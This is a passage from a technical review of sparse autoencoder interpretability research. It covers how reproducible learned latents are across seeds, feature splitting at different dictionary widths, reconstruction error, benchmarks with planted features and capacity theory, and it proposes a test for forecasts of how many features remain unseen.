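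Part of the variation between runs comes from the encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual single encoding step with a search for the best sparse combination for each input. In 16 artificial settings, the method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries agreed across seeds 17.6% better than the average of six sparse autoencoder methods. If an improved encoder makes runs agree more, some of the singletons in an ordinary set of runs come from the training method.

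### Which latents fail to reappear

Latents that fire rarely are less likely to reappear in another run, but firing frequency predicts this only weakly. In the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often appeared in all nine runs and those that fired least often appeared in only one. Yet many orphans fired more often than latents that appeared in every run.

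*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested how well a researcher could predict stability from a single run. Firing frequency alone distinguished a stable latent from an unstable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining six statistics from the same run raised this to 87%, and a predictor fitted to one run worked almost as well on another. This could identify reproducible latents without training many runs. It would not give the number of missing directions, because that depends on exactly how rare the unstable ones are.

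Paulo and Belrose also had a language model write an explanation of each latent and tested how well the explanation predicted where the latent fired. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but many orphans scored well too. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A single run can evidently miss directions that people would find interpretable.

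Gerasimov and colleagues also found that explanations of unstable latents tended to describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Div", while explanations of stable ones more often described phrases, grammar or meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, the language model GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

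For the thinned IBP, which counts only interpretable features, these results favour a probability q(θ) that varies with prevalence rather than a constant q. In one anchor run, about 1,020 unstable and 6,550 stable latents had explanations that scored above 0.7. If Gerasimov and colleagues scored every latent in that run, these are about 64% of the unstable latents and 77% of the stable ones. Applying these shares to the Pythia forecast of 11,100 new latents gives about 7,100 to 8,500 interpretable ones. The lower share is the better guess because most new latents are rare, although it comes from a different model.

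Even the lower share may be too high. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 network with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Few of its latents reappeared across seeds, yet many still received high explanation scores. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a singleton is a feature of the model.

### Missing features or different cuts

The simplest explanation for why each run produces new latents is that it samples from a large stock of real features. A dictionary has only F directions, so each run learns the most useful features and fills the remaining directions with some of the many rare ones. If so, the singletons are real features, and so are most of the 11,000 new latents forecast for the next run.

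Alternatively, the runs may divide the same part of activation space into different features. Another run could then add features to the count without covering any more of the space.

Gerasimov and colleagues give evidence for this second explanation. Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared, but the unstable directions of one run lay largely in the same subspace as those of another. Sets of unstable directions also occupied fewer of the 768 dimensions, with an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for stable sets of the same size. But 450 dimensions is more than half of the space, so sharing such a subspace is only a modest constraint.

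They then tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability. They generated 32-dimensional artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 unrestricted features in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly, even though the runs consistently recovered the plane.

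In this example, the number of pooled directions would be wrong whether or not it levelled off. A plane has room for at most seven directions whose cosines with one another are all below 0.7, so a pool restricted to the plane would stop at seven columns while the true number of features was 20. In a subspace with many dimensions, the pool would instead grow past the true number. Two random directions in a 100-dimensional subspace have less than a one in a trillion chance of a cosine above 0.7. If each run picked its directions there at random, practically none would reappear, and every run would keep adding the same number of new columns. This would produce the constant offset that Paulo and Belrose found, even though there were no new features.

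Li tried to reproduce each decoder direction from one run's Pythia-70M dictionary as a sum of up to 32 directions from another run's, with a cosine of at least 0.9. About 20% needed only one direction, which is an ordinary match, another 51% needed between 2 and 32, and the remaining 29% could not be reproduced. When Li rotated the second dictionary at random, the method reproduced essentially none, so having many directions to choose from does not alone explain the successes.

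More than half of the latents without a single match were therefore combinations of directions that the other run already had. An auditor could still want to know about some of these combinations, such as the algebra latent that absorbs "mathematics". The 29% could be poorly trained latents rather than new features.

Unstable latents also individually contribute little to reconstructing the network's activations. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. This still reduced the explained variance and the model's ability to predict the next token much less than removing the stable ones did. Unstable latents may still be just as important to an auditor.

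Ghosh and colleagues set out conditions under which dictionaries trained on different amounts of data must converge to the same directions. As well as more data and successful training, the conditions require a training objective with a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, runs can keep producing different directions however much data they use, and counting the distinct directions does not give the number of features.

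Both explanations can be partly true. In the artificial example, the plane contained 20 real features, but no run identified them reliably. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by taking activations in which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracting what the other latents explained, and clustering the results. To do this, they had to supply the number of features in the plane, which is the number a researcher would want to estimate.

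## Wider dictionaries and known ground truth

Besides repeating training runs, researchers can look for missing features by training a wider dictionary. They train all of its latents from scratch rather than adding new ones to the narrower dictionary. Some of these latents represent features that the narrower dictionary lacked, and others are finer versions of latents it already had.

### New latents and finer versions of old ones

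In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2. For each pair of dictionaries, they called a latent in the wider one novel if no direction in the narrower one had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it. About 35% of latents were novel overall, compared with 43% (657 of 1,536) in the pair they studied most closely, which had widths of 768 and 1,536.

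They then inserted each of the 1,536 latents into the narrower dictionary, one at a time. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart had a similarity of only 0.35 and responded to words such as "suggest" and "report". Of the other 879, 598 increased the error, because the narrower dictionary already represented their information and inserting them counted it twice.

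Many of these other latents come from feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. The narrowest dictionary had one latent for weekdays, while the dictionary with 49,152 latents had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Splitting adds columns to an incidence matrix even when the narrower dictionary already covered the subject.

Bussmann and Leask also pooled dictionaries of different widths, again keeping only directions with similarities below 0.7. The seven dictionaries of up to 49,152 latents have 97,536 latents in total, of which about 40,000 remained after pooling. This pool reconstructed activations better than the single dictionary of 98,304 latents, partly because pooled dictionaries use more latents per token.

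Splitting may be temporary. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in all five wider dictionaries.

They also followed a feature for the initial letter "a". In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 87% of the inputs beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the general latent still fired on every "ah" input but on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because "ab", "ap" and "as" now had latents of their own. At much larger widths, a good general latent returned, so a researcher who looked only at the middle widths could wrongly conclude that the network had no general feature. The dip in coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower dictionaries as many active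 latents as the widest ones, so they suspect that splitting results mainly from having too few active latents.

### How common a feature must be

In the simplest account of dictionary width, each feature needs one latent, and the most common features get latents first during training. Templeton and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had its own latent only if it occurred often enough in the data, and wider dictionaries included rarer concepts.

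Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a dictionary of width F recovers every feature whose prevalence exceeds a constant times the combined prevalence of all features ranked beyond F. If prevalence is proportional to 1/rank^a, with a above 1, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows as F^(1 − 1/a). With a = 1.2, the steepest slope that Peter and Søgaard measured for latents, a dictionary must be 64 times as wide to double that number. Peng and colleagues recovered far more features in simulations than the proof guarantees, so the guarantee is probably very loose.

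Wider dictionaries also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to settle grew roughly as F^0.65. Doubling the width therefore takes about 57% more tokens, or about 22% fewer per latent. They point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal.

The dictionaries in recent papers on wide dictionaries are still much smaller than the one with 34 million latents that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024. Those for Qwen3-1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. On attention layers, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably, which He and colleagues tentatively attribute to feature splitting and absorption.

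In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B. On 113 classification tasks, they measured how well the best single latent detected a known concept. Making BatchTopK dictionaries 32 times as wide improved accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. With BeFOND, which the paper introduces, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9%. The tasks use concepts that people chose in advance, so they are weak evidence of how many rare features the extra latents captured.

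### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 splits the reconstruction error into a part that shrinks with width and a floor that depends only on k, the number of active latents. An error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. With k = 128, the formula gives these values:

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
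| 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 16 million | 0.055 | 0.177 | 0.232 |

At 16 million latents, the floor would account for about three-quarters of the error. But the floor comes from fitting a curve and isn't a hard limit. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary, with latents in every direction, could reconstruct everything without error using one active latent. We would learn nothing about the network's features from those latents.

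In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) subtracted each reconstruction from the original activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then tried to predict the remaining error with a linear function of the activations. The function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. They called the unexplained part nonlinear error.

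In middle layers of Gemma 2, when dictionaries got wider but the number of active latents stayed the same, the linear part of the error shrank while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the features a wider dictionary would add lie mainly in the linear part. To support this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and learned latents that were less interpretable.

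If they are right, some of the unexplained variance would remain no matter how many features a dictionary captured. Removing the nonlinear part still harms the model's predictions about as much, relative to its size, as removing the linear part. An auditor therefore can't ignore it or convert it into a number of missing features.

### Curved features

An autoencoder can split a curved feature, such as a circle of weekdays, among many latents, and its training loss keeps falling slightly as each latent covers a shorter arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* analyzes when these features take up latents that would otherwise represent rarer ones.

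The paper's model assumes that prevalence is proportional to 1/rank^a and that giving n latents to a feature makes its loss proportional to n^(−b). Training divides the F latents among the features to minimize the total loss, weighted by prevalence. The outcome depends on b:

- If b is greater than a − 1, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to F.
- If b is less than a − 1, that number grows only as F^((1 + b)/a).

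With a = 1.5 and b = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.4 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this shortfall. In one simulation with a = 1.5, only the most common feature was curved, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

The paper leaves open whether real dictionaries behave this way. The slopes that Peter and Søgaard measured for latents would require b below 0.2, though the slope for features may differ. In the paper's own tests, the loss levelled off early when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as real activations may.

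Merging similar directions would remove most duplicates on a circle but would help less with curved features that extend over many dimensions.

### A count that levels off

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature count that stops growing as dictionaries widen is complete. They used networks of 64 neurons that learned three small tasks. Each task was to decide whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even, so the networks had few meaningful features to learn. The dictionaries had between 32 and 1,024 latents.

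With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features. The researcher's choice of penalty can therefore determine whether the same network appears to have a limited number of features or an ever-growing one.

Instead of counting latents, they calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and take the effective number of features to be e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. This equals the number of latents if all are equally active, but it gives rare ones very little weight. If 100 equally active latents account for 99% of the activation and 10,000 rare ones share the other 1% equally, the effective number is about 111, so the rare latents add only 11. A levelling-off in this measure is therefore weak evidence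 that a dictionary has found the rare features.

### Recovering planted features

Artificial data allow a direct check, because the researcher decides what the features are. *SynthSAEBench* plants 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions. For each sample, it randomly chooses which features are present, gives each a strength and adds up their directions. The most common feature appears in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%, with an average of 34 features per sample. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can appear only with its parent and never with a sibling, much as a golden retriever is always a dog and a dog is never a bird.

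The benchmark's standard test uses dictionaries of 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of real dictionaries. None of the five dictionary types tested recovered the features perfectly. The test scores each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature using F1, which is 1 if the latent fires exactly when the feature is present. The best dictionary type averaged about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Most of what the latents missed was therefore available in the activations.

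A dictionary could reconstruct these data well without accurately recovering the planted directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a JumpReLU dictionary that explained 88.9% of the variance, but the average best cosine similarity between planted and learned directions was only 0.50.

Vafaii and colleagues gave each method 16,384 latents, one for every planted feature. The table shows the average similarity after one-to-one matching, the F1 score for the rarest quarter of the features, and the number of dead latents.

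| Method | Similarity | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, modified to revive dead latents | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | fewer than 1 |

Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time, subtracting what each explains before choosing the next. It did well here but recovered features poorly in *SynthSAEBench*'s own tests with 4,096 latents, so a method that works at one width may not work at another.

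BeFOND uses repeated steps, rather than an encoder, to infer which features are present. During these steps, latents that could explain the same part of the activations suppress one another. BeFOND also rescales its updates to cancel the slower learning of rare features. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's prevalence. The most common feature here is 800 times as common as the rarest, so in a simplified analysis the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. The Adam optimizer, which many autoencoders use, lowers this minimum to 28 times. Training BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK.

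All the methods had the same 16,384 features to find, so the number that the first JumpReLU dictionary missed reflects its training at least as much as the data. Even BeFOND's success may not extend to language models, where some features probably occur less than once in a million tokens.

### Capacity and uniqueness

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that a layer's size only weakly limits how many features it can store. They consider a layer that stores m features, of which at most k are present at once, and require a linear readout to recover each one approximately. They prove that a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough, and that nearly this many are necessary. For a given k, doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of features that can fit, so if one layer had room for 10,000, a layer twice as wide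 would have room for about 100 million. A trained model may store far fewer features than could fit.

Counting features requires a unique set of features to count, and low reconstruction error does not guarantee one. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give an example with four planted features in which an autoencoder reaches almost zero error without recovering any of them.

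This can happen with only two features. Suppose they point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths that are never negative, and three latents point along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When only the first feature is present, the first two latents activate, and their directions add up to a multiple of (1, 0). When only the second is present, the first and third latents activate, and their directions add up to a multiple of (0, 1). With suitable scaling, the three latents reconstruct every mixture exactly, but none of them points along either feature. An incidence matrix built from the latents would have three columns instead of two.

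The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues needs stronger conditions:

- Each activation is an exact sum of at most k features.
- The directions are distinct enough that two different sets of feature strengths, each with at most k features, never produce the same activation.
- Every combination of k features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary with equally distinct directions can reconstruct the activations exactly with the same width and the same k. None can do so with fewer than k active latents, and a narrower dictionary would need at least 2k. But the theorem doesn't rule out a wider dictionary with k or more active latents. So a researcher who doesn't know the true width or the true k can't use exact reconstruction to prove that the number of latents is right.

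The third condition is also very hard to meet. With 10,000 features and k = 50, there are about 10¹³⁵ combinations, far more than any collection of text could contain.

### Testing a forecast on planted features

No published study appears to have tested an unseen-feature forecast on planted features, but the tools for such a test exist. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) divides *SynthSAEBench*'s features into the 4,096 most common, which it assumes a dictionary of that width learns, and the 12,288 others. It also includes a perfect dictionary, with the correct directions and activations, as a control. A test of forecasts could start with a perfect dictionary and then move to learned ones.

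The first stage would use the planted features directly, with samples as rows:

1. **Choose the prevalences.** The benchmark's defaults are too easy, because even the rarest feature has less than a 1% chance of staying absent from 10,000 samples. They also decline too slowly with rank for an IBP. A second set could come from an IBP with α = 34, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, leaving out features rarer than one in a million. This gives about 43,000 features, still with 34 per sample. The researcher would run both sets with and without the trees and correlations.
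2. **Hide the answer.** The forecaster sees only which features appear in each of the first 1,000 samples. The total, the prevalences and all later samples stay hidden. In the second set, with independent features, about 2,300 features should have appeared by then.
3. **Make the forecasts.** Each method gives a 95% interval for the number of new features in the next 1,000 samples and in the next 20,000. The expected answers in the second set are about 960 and 7,800.
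4. **Score the intervals.** The standard interval score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true number. Lower scores are better.

The score favors narrow intervals but penalizes those that miss the true number. In the earlier example with K = 3,470, the IBP's interval was 1,402 to 1,553 and the gamma mixture's was 1,388 to 1,568. If the true number were 1,500, the IBP would score better, with 151 against 180. If it were 1,600, both intervals would miss it and the IBP would score worse, with 2,031 against 1,460. Dividing each score by the true number makes scores comparable across large and small datasets.

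The methods should include Good-Toulmin for the shorter horizon and the power-law formula for both horizons, to show whether a prior improves on simpler methods. The generator produces hundreds of thousands of samples per second, so a researcher could repeat this stage with 1,000 newly planted datasets and check whether about 950 of the intervals contain the true number.

The second stage would use each training run as a row. A researcher would train 40 dictionaries from different seeds on one planted dataset, give the forecaster 10 of them and use it to predict how many new directions the other 30 contain. With 4,096 latents, one dictionary takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on a single high-end processor, so 40 would take 10 to 13 hours. The researcher would need several planted datasets, because 40 runs on one dataset give only one independent test.

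Here the researcher can also check which of the new directions are real. A direction could count as a planted feature if its cosine similarity to that feature is above 0.8, the threshold that Vafaii and colleagues use. The researcher can then count both the new directions in the 30 hidden runs and the planted features found there for the first time. A forecast could match the first count but be far above the second. The researcher could also measure the share of directions that match a planted feature, separately for common and rare directions, and use it to thin the forecast so that it includes only real features.

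The researcher should report how many planted features no run finds. Dictionaries of 4,096 latents may keep finding the same common features, so a forecast of few new ones could be accurate while thousands remain undiscovered. If a method does well in the first stage but badly in the second, the likely causes are the learned dictionaries and the rule for matching their latents. If it fails in the first stage, its assumptions about prevalence or dependence are wrong for those data.
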